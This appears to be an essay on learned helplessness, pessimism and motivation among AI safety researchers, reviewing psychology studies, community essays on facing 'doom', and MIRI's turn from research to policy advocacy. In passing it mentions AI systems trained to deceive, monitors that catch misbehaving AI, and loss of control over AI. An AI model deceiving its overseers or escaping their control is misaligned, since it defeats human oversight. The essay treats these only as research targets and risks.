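*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes how Seligman and Steven Maier then separated the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. One group of eight dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group got the same shocks as a partner in the first, but its panel did nothing. A third group got no shocks. Six of the eight dogs without control later never escaped, while the other two groups escaped readily. Groups of eight are small, but in several years of experiments about two thirds of 150 dogs given inescapable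 shocks became helpless, compared with about 5% of several hundred other dogs.

Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. An animal has control over an outcome if:

P(outcome if it acts) ≠ P(outcome if it doesn't act)

Marginal impact is also the difference between these two probabilities. A researcher whose work would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 5.5% has some control over survival, even though catastrophe remains likely. Someone who thinks survival is 95% likely but can't change those odds has none. The dogs became helpless because their actions made no difference, which isn't the same as facing poor odds.

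At first Maier and Seligman thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and expected the same in the new box. In 2016 they reversed this explanation and concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged shocks, and that animals learn when they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reviews the evidence, which comes mostly from male rats. Long exposure to shocks strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes the rat passive and fearful. If the rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, a circuit in its prefrontal cortex responds to that control and quietens the brainstem cells.

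The best evidence for the new account comes from experiments on the circuit. When researchers silenced it, rats that could stop the shocks still learned to turn the wheel, but later became as passive as rats that had no control. When they activated it in rats without control, those rats later escaped well. The new account also explains a puzzling result from 1967, when half the dogs tested after 24 hours never escaped, compared with only one in eight of those tested after 48 hours or more. A learned belief shouldn't disappear that quickly, but an overactive group of brain cells can recover in a few days. Protection lasts much longer, and young rats that had experienced control were still protected 56 days later.

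The revised explanation has gaps. Control did not protect female rats, which learned to turn the wheel as well as males did but relied on a brain system for habits. It did protect them when researchers switched off the habit system or blocked some of the effects of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A critique, *Is Learned Helplessness Learned*, argues that the evidence for the reversal is still insufficient. Richter, Sartorius and colleagues (2014), in *A matter of timing*, say that problems with reproducing helplessness limit its use as an animal model of depression. The evidence that control matters is stronger than the evidence for either explanation of why it does.

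### Helplessness in people

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, ran four experiments with 24 students each. Some students heard a loud tone they couldn't stop or worked on puzzles with no solution. They then had a task that could be done, either stopping a tone by sliding a knob or solving anagrams. Helplessness carried over from one kind of task to the other. For example, students who had heard the unstoppable tone left more anagrams unsolved, although they weren't significantly slower to spot the letter pattern that solved all of them.

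Failure may harm judgement as well as effort. *Exposure to Unsolvable Anagrams Impairs Performance on the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that people who had struggled with impossible anagrams made worse choices in a card game where players must work out which decks lose money over time.

These experiments are much milder than the ones on dogs. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* notes that volunteers face nothing traumatic and can leave whenever they like, so they always have some control. It is hard to know whether a bad half-hour in a laboratory affects people the way years of discouraging work do.

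In a recent experiment, reported in *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley tried to separate the effect of having little control from the effect of having low odds of success. They had 93 people play an online game in which they moved two sliders to keep a third inside a target zone. In the training rounds, the sliders had either a strong, steady effect or a weak, erratic one, and the zone was either wide or narrow. In the test rounds, everybody's sliders worked well, but people who had trained with little control made about 4.6 fewer moves on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). People who had trained with the narrow zone, and so had less chance of success, made only 0.7 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

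This suggests that lack of control discourages people more than low odds do, but the experiment is too small to settle it. The true effect of the narrow zone could be anything from about four fewer moves to three more, so it could be nearly as large as the effect of control. The low-control rounds also had more random noise, which may explain some of the discouragement. Hew and Bramley cite contrary evidence from a 2014 experiment by Teodorescu and Erev, in which the frequency of rewards did more to prevent helplessness than actual control did.

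*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports an experiment in which depressed people performed much better when they blamed their failures on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. If this holds more widely, a researcher who thinks AI safety is extremely hard is less likely to give up than one who thinks they are bad at it.

### How people value a small rise in the odds

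Low odds do distort judgement in another way. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to value gambles with stated probabilities. The students behaved as if they replaced each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For gains, the best estimate was about 0.61, which produces these weights:

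| Rise in the probability of winning | Rise in weight |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 5.5 points |
| 0% to 5% | 13.2 points |
| 5% to 10% | 5.5 points |
| 50% to 55% | 2.6 points |
| 95% to 100% | 20.7 points |

A rise from 0% to 5% therefore counts about five times as much as one from 50% to 55%, although both add five points. People value an improvement highly when it makes an impossible win possible or a likely win certain, and much less when it falls in between. The general pattern has held up well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 choice problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found most of the same results, though often in weaker form.

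On this curve, a rise from 0% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 5% to 10%, which is five times as large. This is dangerous for pessimists who round humanity's existing chance down to zero. To them, a desperate scheme that seems to offer a 1% chance will look like the difference between no hope and some hope, while ordinary work that would add several percentage points to an existing 5% will look routine. Low odds can therefore lead people to put false confidence in long shots as well as to give up.

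The pattern can reverse when people learn the odds by trial and error. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. About half of those who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with a fifth of those who had to learn them by sampling. Many in the second group had rarely or never seen the large prize. Similarly, people may give too much weight to a research idea's 5% chance of success when they read about it, but treat such an idea as worthless after watching ten like it fail.

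### The people who can't be helped

A gain can also seem smaller because of what it leaves undone. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, argue that people help less when they are thinking about others they can't help, even though those others don't affect how much good the help does. They call this a false sense of being ineffective.

In the first experiment, 94 Swedish students could donate some of the 70 kronor they had just earned. Those who read about one hungry child gave 26.5 kronor on average. Those who read about two children, and learned that the money would go to one or the other, gave 20.2 kronor, about a quarter less. Not knowing which child would benefit may explain part of the difference.

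In later experiments, researchers made clear to participants which child they could help, but measured feelings instead of donations. Västfjäll and colleagues asked 543 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how much "warm glow" they would expect from helping.

| Children they could help | Children they couldn't help | Average warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 |
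| 2 | 0 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 |

The drop from 54.9 to 47.1 is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. The last two rows show slight, non-significant differences in the opposite direction from the one expected, but the expected drop did appear when the same people rated both situations. The evidence that people feel less good is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give less.

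Earlier experiments with larger numbers support the general idea. People were less willing to send clean water that would save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000. 4,500 people is 41% of the smaller camp and less than 2% of the larger one.

The researcher choosing a project that would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 5.5% can make the same mistake. The project adds half a percentage point, increases the chance of survival by a tenth, and removes 1/190 of the risk. These all describe the same gain, but the last is probably the most discouraging because it draws attention to everything the project can't fix. To compare projects fairly, the researcher should describe them all in the same way.

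### Whether sad people judge better

Some people suspect that pessimists see the world more clearly. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes the best-known evidence, a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Students chose on each trial whether to press a button that might turn on a light, but the light came on regardless of what they did. Mildly depressed students were better at recognising this, while the others thought they had some control. Psychologists call this result depressive realism.

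Later work found explanations that don't credit depressed people with better judgement. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, the effect appeared only when there were long gaps between trials and the light came on often. During the gaps, nobody could press the button and the light never came on. Someone who counts that time has good reason to think that pressing and the light go together, so the students who weren't depressed may have been right. *Illusions of causality* suggests that depressed people act less. Someone who presses the button less often sees fewer coincidences between pressing and the light, and sees more of what happens without pressing.

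*Illusions of causality* also reported that many experiments had reproduced the effect, but a more careful test in 2022 did not. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues registered their plan in advance, then gave a similar task to about 250 online workers and 134 students. They found no link between depressive symptoms and either the illusion of control or overconfidence.

A gloomy mood is therefore no reason to trust or dismiss someone's forecast of catastrophe. Even the original result was about people's judgements of their control over a light, not their predictions about the world. People in a good mood cannot be assumed to be accurate either, since people are often overoptimistic about their plans.

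### Whether messages of doom stop people acting

Frightening messages usually persuade people, at least a little. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, mostly from research on health. Messages that aroused fear changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective about the danger. The researchers found no conditions in which fear reliably backfired.

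A stricter 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok gives more reason for caution. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it, and that measured what people then did. Only a handful qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people thought they could respond effectively. A message that AI will probably kill everyone, and that nothing anybody does is likely to prevent it, presents a threat without offering an effective response.

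The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention, a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the number of trees people earned in a tedious task. They could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and each page they completed paid for a real tree.

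None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it, including some that weren't gloomy, such as an appeal to work together. The interventions that reduced it also took the longest, so people may have had less time or patience left. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message wasn't one of them. The researchers suggest the gloomy message may have made planting trees seem futile, as in learned helplessness, but they didn't test that explanation.

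Gloomy messages also reduced support for climate policies among people who had doubts about climate change. A campaigner who judges a message by how widely people share it could therefore choose one that loses votes and volunteers. But people who shared more also tended to plant more trees, so sharing doesn't seem to have made them less willing to help.

Studies of AI risk messages have measured beliefs and provide very little evidence about effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median risk estimate among 89 attendees at a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book rose from 50% to 70%. These estimates were for unimpeded AI development, so they were closer to default forecasts than to overall ones. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered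 theirs and none raised it. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read texts about AI safety, and their concern rose so slightly that the rise could have been due to chance. The two results are consistent, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from reading them again. But neither study measured whether anyone changed jobs, gave money or worked harder afterwards, and the climate experiment shows that opinions and effort can move in opposite directions.

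### How AI safety workers are coping

There is hardly any systematic evidence about distress, burnout or lost motivation among people who work on AI safety. The available material is mostly guesses and personal accounts, which range from calm to months of depression. A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal for dignity points guessed that roughly 10 to 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by expecting doom, but admitted to knowing little about their state of mind, so that range isn't usable as data.

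Many of the Anthropic and OpenAI employees whose fears Mills reported in November 2026 still go to work. This shows that people can be frightened and keep working, but the evidence leaves out anyone who has already quit. A useful survey would have to follow the same people for several years, include those who leave, and compare them with people in similarly demanding jobs. It should also measure separately how likely they think catastrophe is and how much they think their own work matters. Otherwise it couldn't show whether unhappy researchers are reacting to the forecast, a feeling of uselessness, or long hours.

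### Low odds, lack of control and the way a goal is described

Lack of control has the strongest evidence behind it, at least in animals, and AI safety workers may feel they lack control even when their work matters. A dog that presses a working panel feels the shock stop. But a researcher who raises humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point will never see the difference, so the work can feel like pressing a panel that does nothing. Nearer results, such as whether a new monitoring tool catches a misbehaving AI system, are easier to see.

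But a sense of control can come from work that has little to do with survival, and being busy isn't evidence of impact. In Hew and Bramley's game, people who made more ineffective moves in training also made more moves in the test. A researcher should therefore choose a project for its estimated effect on survival, and then look for visible results within it.

Low odds have less clear effects. In experiments, low odds alone haven't reliably made people give up, and stated small chances tend to attract people more than they should. How a goal is described modestly affects how helping feels, and perhaps how much people do. If a research group's effort is falling, its leader should find out which of these is responsible, because telling people that survival is more likely than they think won't help someone who believes their own project is useless.

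Someone who judges a project hopeless is sometimes right. A dog that lies still when nothing can stop the shock loses nothing by it, and a researcher whose project has no marginal impact should stop working on it. The dogs' mistake was to stay still after the situation had changed. Someone who abandons a project as hopeless can avoid that mistake by checking on it periodically, as a conservation agency should with a species it has dropped.

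## Staying motivated without believing the plan will work

One way to keep working on a problem that looks hopeless is to believe that your own plan will solve it. Most people readily believe in their own plans. They expect to finish projects sooner than they actually do, even when they know that similar projects ran late, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy.

### How plans become too optimistic

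In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could. They took 56 days on average, and only about 30% finished in the time they had predicted.

Large organisations make similar errors. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that 258 transport projects in 20 countries had cost an average of 28% more than forecast, and nearly nine in ten had gone over their estimates. The researchers mostly blamed promoters who deliberately quoted low prices to get projects approved. AI safety groups that compete for donations have a similar incentive to oversell their plans, so a donor should discount a confident proposal even if its author knows it is too optimistic.

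Wishful thinking means judging something more likely because you want it to happen. In surveys of eight American presidential elections between 1952 and 1980, people expected their preferred candidate to win by about four to one. That doesn't prove the wish caused the belief, since supporters often live among people who agree with them. Cade Massey, Joseph Simmons and David Armor found better evidence by collecting weekly predictions from American football fans. The fans earned money for accuracy and saw the results every week, but they still overrated their favourite teams, and the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. A researcher whose plan will get one real test, if any, has much less chance to notice the same error.

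### What optimism does for performance

A false belief might still be worth having if it made people work better. In 2015, Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore found that optimism made people persist longer at a task but improved their results less than others expected. Buehler and two colleagues found that nudging people to predict an earlier finish made them finish sooner if the job took a single session, but not if it took several, as AI safety research nearly always does.

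Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer followed 83 German students who were about to leave university. Two years later, students who had expected to find a good job had done better than the rest, while those who had often daydreamed about one had sent fewer applications and received fewer offers. The expectations may not have caused the success, because able students have good reason to expect it.

Some people do well while expecting to fail. In 1986 Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied students they called defensive pessimists, who set low expectations and think through everything that could go wrong. These students usually did as well as optimists, but did worse after an experimenter assured them they would succeed. Telling frightened researchers that everything will be fine would be untrue, and it could also harm the work of some of them.

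### Five ways to face a bad forecast

Researchers who expect catastrophe have looked for ways to stay motivated without becoming more optimistic. *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026) points out that society has no established guidance on how to feel about this, so people have to work it out for themselves. Yudkowsky, Ladish and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, each published an answer within two weeks in April 2022. Bloom, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ruby, responded that month with *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* and followed it in 2025 with *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. Soares had already written about mood in 2015.

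| | What to aim at | What to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Better odds of survival, counted as dignity | The honest forecast, however bad |
| Ladish | Survival | Defeat is likely, but a way to win may turn up |
| Turner | Saving the people one loves | Defeat is likely, but that is no reason to change the goal |
| Bloom | As much value as possible, now and later | The honest forecast, including its uncertainty |
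| Soares | Doing the work at hand well | The honest forecast, without a mood to match |

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these helps people make better plans, so existing psychology research can only support or cast doubt on the assumptions behind them.

### Dignity as a motive

Yudkowsky advises people to make raising the log-odds of survival their goal, since they can achieve that but probably won't achieve survival itself. According to *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds*, changing the goal this way distorts people's plans less than wrongly believing that survival is likely. They would draw other conclusions from that false belief, leading to poor predictions about AI and silly decisions.

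In a footnote, Bloom suggests another advantage. As Bloom remembers it, Yudkowsky once claimed that most people can't work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 3% can't honestly feel that confident about surviving, but they might be 70% sure of earning a dignity point.

The 70% figure fits badly with research on goals. In a 2002 review, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reported that harder goals improved performance by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations, provided people were able and committed. However, people who miss a hard goal in such experiments have usually still achieved something, such as solving more problems than before, which isn't true of someone who works for humanity's survival and fails.

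The evidence for setting nearer goals is more encouraging. In 1981 Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk gave 42 pages of subtraction problems to children who were struggling with arithmetic. Those who aimed to finish six pages in each session made rapid progress. Aiming to finish all 42 pages by the end of seven sessions had no measurable benefit. Dignity points are also reachable, but nobody can confirm that a researcher has earned one the way a child can see that a page is finished.

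A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* gave a more practical reason for judging plans by dignity: people may be able to see which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to have no chance of preventing extinction. Suppose two teams want to test a method for catching deceptive AI systems. One would test it on systems with no reason to deceive anyone, and the other on systems trained to deceive. Humanity's chance of survival might feel like 0% under either plan, even if one adds three times as much to it as the other. But most researchers could see at once that testing on the deceptive systems is the more serious attempt.

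Christopher Hsee found something similar in 1996, when he asked people to price second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the intact one or $20 for the larger one. Those who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the larger one. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number is hard to judge without another dictionary for comparison. Similarly, comparing two plans side by side may reveal differences that separate estimates would miss.

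This helps only if the more dignified plan does more for survival. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick call attribute substitution. Someone who asks which plan is more dignified may choose the one that looks more respectable. The commenter saw this danger and wanted dignity to mean acting sanely and caring about survival, not avoiding a fuss. The comparison also gives only a ranking, so a donor deciding whether the tougher test is worth five times the money still needs at least a rough estimate of how much more it would help.

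### Keeping survival as the goal

Ladish rejects the word "dignity" partly because it makes him think of terminally ill people who have stopped fighting. He finds hope useful and likes to imagine a wonderful future, though he accepts that it probably won't happen. He also reports that a leading alignment researcher lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. Ladish is very confident that talk of dying with dignity harmed his own work, but much less confident that his alternative would suit everybody.

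His approach can fail if people start planning as though convenient assumptions were true. Bloom has a different concern in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), that people who look for a way to win may try to devise a complete strategy, which is probably too hard. Better tools for understanding AI systems, for example, would be useful even without one.

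Turner objects that aiming for dignity changes which plans people look for. In an example quoted in Bloom's collection, Turner's mother is locked in a vault, and Turner argues that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans that get her out. If dignity simply means better odds of survival, people should find the same plans either way. But someone who wants to have made an honourable effort may stop at a plan that will look good afterwards, instead of continuing to look, as someone who wants their mother back would, and accepting an embarrassing plan if it is the best one.

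Bloom replies that the searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. When Bloom's wife had cancer, Bloom did many things to avoid finding out later that something untried might have helped. She recovered. The example shows that fear of regret can make someone thorough, but cancer patients can also learn from doctors and test results whether a treatment is working. AI safety researchers get far less feedback, so they could more easily mistake an honourable effort for an effective one. Turner's warning is therefore more useful to them than it would have been to Bloom's family.

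Turner's own approach has a weakness too. Bloom thinks it sounds like denial, and encourages anyone who feels that way to face their forecast before resuming the fight. This matters because, as with the football fans, the more someone wants to rescue a particular person, the more likely they may be to overrate a plan for doing it.

### Hope at very low odds

Some people despair over climate change because they think cutting their own emissions achieves nothing, and others because they think they personally can't make a difference. In 2014 the philosopher Catriona McKinnon argued that neither belief justifies despair, which she treats as the loss of hope. To hope for something, a person has to want it and think it possible, and very unlikely things are still possible. She also thinks that hope helps people act effectively.

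This is a good reply to someone who rounds 1% down to zero, but it doesn't show that they should do anything. A lottery player can hope without being able to influence the draw. Working on AI safety is justified only if the person's work can also change the odds at least a little.

The philosopher Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients who join a drug trial and agree that it has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both want to be cured, but one hopes only faintly, while the other says hope keeps her going. Martin concludes that hope involves more than a wish and a probability, because the second patient also treats the small chance as reason enough to plan around a possible cure and look forward to it. Ladish and Yudkowsky could likewise agree on every forecast and still differ in how much they hope.

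*EU maximizing in a gloomy world* quotes Karl Popper's remark that optimism is a duty and gives as the reason that only optimists work to improve the world. The defensive pessimists are evidence against that claim. Popper's own reason was that the future is open and everyone helps determine it, and a person can accept this without thinking success is likely.

For planning, it is more useful to distinguish between believing a claim and accepting it as a premise. In 1992 Michael Bratman gave the example of someone deciding whether to pay for a whole building project now or do it in stages. They don't know what the subcontractors will charge, so they plan as if every bill will be at the top of its range. They accept this premise only for that decision. They don't believe it, and they wouldn't use the resulting figure if somebody offered them a bet on the total cost.

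A researcher does the same when they design a test for deceptive AI as if companies will act on the results, but choose between projects based on how likely that really is.

The danger is that people start to believe the premise. Bloom suspects that many people who quote a 3% chance of success feel all right because, at gut level, they treat it as much higher. A research leader could check for this by asking people to write down their forecasts before a project starts and again halfway through. If the forecasts have risen and nobody can point to a result that explains the rise, the team has probably started to believe the premise.

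### Accepting feelings without accepting the outcome

Bloom compares expecting catastrophe to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone has the illness. People often try to escape the pain by changing their beliefs or avoiding the subject. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recommends treating the pain as tolerable and letting it exist alongside other feelings, while still trying to change the outcome. A person who does this can work without first having to feel better or deceive themselves.

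Bloom based this on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which patients learn to make room for painful thoughts and act on their values anyway. A 2015 meta-analysis of 39 randomised trials with 1,821 patients found that the therapy worked better than a waiting list, a placebo or usual care, by 0.57 standard deviations, and about as well as established treatments. The trials measured health problems rather than the quality of plans, and the patients had a therapist instead of an online guide.

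Bloom also warns that discomfort can make forecasts too gloomy. Uncertainty is hard to bear, which tempts people to conclude that doom is certain, and extreme pessimism protects them from disappointment. Bloom feels this pressure but resists it, guessing that humanity might have a 3% or 5% chance of getting lucky.

Experiments make both effects plausible. In 2016 Archy de Berker and colleagues gave 45 volunteers electric shocks and found that they were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when it was certain. In 1996 James Shepperd and two colleagues found that students lowered their predictions of their exam marks as the results drew near, and ended up predicting marks that were too low. The students seem to have been bracing for bad news. A researcher whose forecast gets worse should therefore be able to name the evidence that changed it.

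Bloom's method can fail if accepting painful thoughts turns into dwelling on them. Bloom deliberately looks at the prospect of doom, thinks most people do this far too little, and expects to overdo it. One reader thought the guide resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, because it seemed to keep reworking the case for doom in the hope of feeling differently. Bloom also suspects that depression makes people's predictions gloomier, so someone who keeps thinking about catastrophe to be accurate could end up less accurate.

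### Moods that don't follow the news

Soares thinks people shouldn't adjust their mood to the state of the world. He imagines each person's mood as a "grim-o-meter" with about seven settings, too few to represent the troubles of billions of people. If it were set by the state of the world, it would always be at the maximum. He thinks grimness is useful when the work in front of someone gets hard and they need to concentrate. At other times, they can know how bad things are and still enjoy a picnic.

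Luisa Rodriguez similarly argues that fear prompts short bursts of drastic action, but that people can't work in that state for months. Research on rest supports both points. A 2017 meta-analysis of 91 samples, with about 38,000 employees, found that people who stopped thinking about work in their free time were less exhausted, slept better and did slightly better at their jobs. Most of the studies couldn't show which came first, and people with easier jobs may find it easier to stop thinking about work.

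Soares's advice is hard to follow on command. One reader agreed with it but couldn't detach their mood from the news, and asked others how to do it. The advice could also become an excuse for ignoring the problem. Bloom accepts putting painful feelings aside for a while but objects to avoiding them in general. C. S. Lewis wrote that if the atomic bomb came, people should be doing sensible human things when it did, such as teaching, playing tennis or bathing the children. Bloom likes the passage but thinks Lewis treated the bomb as something nobody could influence, whereas ordinary citizens can at least lobby governments and companies about AI.

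### Trading effort between worlds

Bloom passes on an idea from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that people can decide how hard to work by making a trade between their selves in different possible worlds. They work harder in the worlds where their efforts make more difference and spend more time on hobbies in the worlds where their efforts make less.

A person can choose a rule now for how many hours to work in each possible world, then follow it in whichever one turns out to be real. Suppose a researcher thinks their field is equally likely to be about to make progress or to be stuck. Each hour per week they work over the coming year would add 0.010 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if the field is about to make progress, and 0.001 if it is stuck.

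| Rule | If making progress | If stuck | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours a week in either case | 0.40 points | 0.04 points | 0.22 points |
| 48 hours if making progress, 32 if stuck | 0.48 points | 0.032 points | 0.256 points |

The flexible rule adds 16% more on average without increasing expected work, but it requires the researcher to find out which situation they are in. If they can't, they have to work the same hours in both.

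Yudkowsky also adjusted his effort to his forecast. He fought hardest when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, knowing that he couldn't keep it up, and partly burned out. When his forecast became much worse, he took some time off and tried a little less hard. But the right number of hours depends on how much good an extra hour does, not on the forecast itself. An hour on a neglected project may do more good at a 1% chance of survival than an hour in a crowded field at 50%.

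People can also shift only a limited amount of effort. The economist John Pencavel studied records of British munitions workers in the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that, and they produced little more in a 70-hour week than in a 56-hour one. A researcher who plans to work 70 hours a week when it matters most will therefore gain much less than you would expect from the table.

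A tired or depressed researcher may wrongly decide that their field is stuck. Before cutting their hours for that reason, they should ask a colleague in a better mood whether the field has stopped making progress. If they only need a rest, they can take one without changing their forecast.

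## How organisations that take the worst case seriously have divided their effort

Organisations also have to decide where extra effort will do the most good, and some have published their forecasts, plans and budgets. They mostly justify their choices without estimating how many percentage points each option would add to humanity's chance of survival. But their choices show what people give up when they can't do everything.

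### MIRI turns from research to persuasion

MIRI has changed direction several times. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, assuming that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such AI safe. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed.

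In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably now take priority over research. Bourgon thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. Bourgon also thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but ranked it first because every other plan the institute knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

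This was partly because people had reacted better than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide halt had been the magazine's most-read page for a week. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom).

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* explains that the new aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. To make room for this, the institute dropped its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of systems that reason and pursue goals. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, one reader said they had at first thought this was a very bad move, because the research might become valuable once AI systems could help with it. After talking to the team, the reader decided the team would do better raising its own money than staying in an organisation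 with little hope for its work.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. A footnote to the strategy update records the dissenting view that the institute was better at research than at public persuasion, and should do technical work that regulators could use to write safety standards. An outside reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. If so, the new strategy could lower the odds of survival.

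Another critic pointed out that hard scientific problems often look hopeless until somebody suddenly solves them, so a bleak outlook in 2024 was weak evidence about later years. The update partly answers this, because MIRI still supported some alignment research but doubted it would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. On that view, a halt would help such a breakthrough arrive in time.

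### What the money bought

MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to *The Problem*. A *New York Times* reporter, in an article that Currier quotes, recalled Yudkowsky putting the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. But Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their 2025 book that the situation isn't hopeless, because people can still prevent anyone from building smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI's new strategy depends on that possibility.

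The book became a bestseller, and in November 2025 the institute's governance team followed it with a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the computing power used to train AI. Members would keep today's safe applications but stop research towards superintelligence. Because members wouldn't trust each other, inspectors would track specialised AI chips and check how their owners used them.

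*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports that the institute expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and had a median budget of $8 million for 2026. About $3.2 million of that was for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, now mainly on governance. The fundraiser raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which helped roughly triple the institute's reserves.

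MIRI reported that its communications team had grown from five people to 13 by March 2026. By the end of June it had started AI StopWatch, a daily news service. The service also covers jobs and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will listen to its views on extinction.

Counting these activities is much easier than telling whether they changed anything. Bourgon testified to Canada's House of Commons in 2025, and MIRI says several members of Congress told it that the book had influenced their thinking. But the treaty is still a draft, and MIRI says it is too early to judge the book's impact or to know whether these conversations will lead to action.

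In the comments on the fundraising post, a MIRI employee accepted that some donors' hesitations were valid. A critic then asked which past projects had succeeded, which had been reasonable failures, and how much money each had received. These are fair questions for an organisation whose main goal, an international halt, has no partial success. Without intermediate results that could have turned out badly, a donor can't tell whether a campaign is slowly working or not working at all.

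*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* supports the emphasis on outreach. Its author describes the steps a policymaker must go through before acting, and says that at the start of the median meeting, a senior policymaker has not reached the first one. If that experience is typical, another meeting may achieve more than another draft treaty. But one person's meetings are a small sample, and policymakers who become convinced will still need a drafted treaty to sign.

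### Four ways governments could respond

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI had explained the reasoning behind the treaty in a May 2025 report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compared four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and judged each by the risks of loss of control over AI, misuse of AI, war, and permanent authoritarian rule. The table follows MIRI's summary of the report.

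| Scenario | What happens | Barnett and Scher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to monitor and stop AI development, then probably use them | The only scenario without an unacceptable risk |
| US national project | The United States races to build superintelligence first | Extreme risk of losing control, and a serious risk of war or permanent authoritarian rule |
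| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to the companies | Slightly less risk of war, much more misuse, and nothing to prevent loss of control |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries deter each other by threatening to wreck rival projects | Could start a war, and countries might still build dangerous systems for profit |

Barnett and Scher use "off switch" to mean the laws, institutions and technology that would let governments shut down dangerous projects and check that nobody was running one in secret. They want governments to build it before agreeing on whether to use it. Building it could take years, so a government that waits for a disaster before starting may be too late. The plan could also win support from people who worry about terrorism but don't expect extinction.

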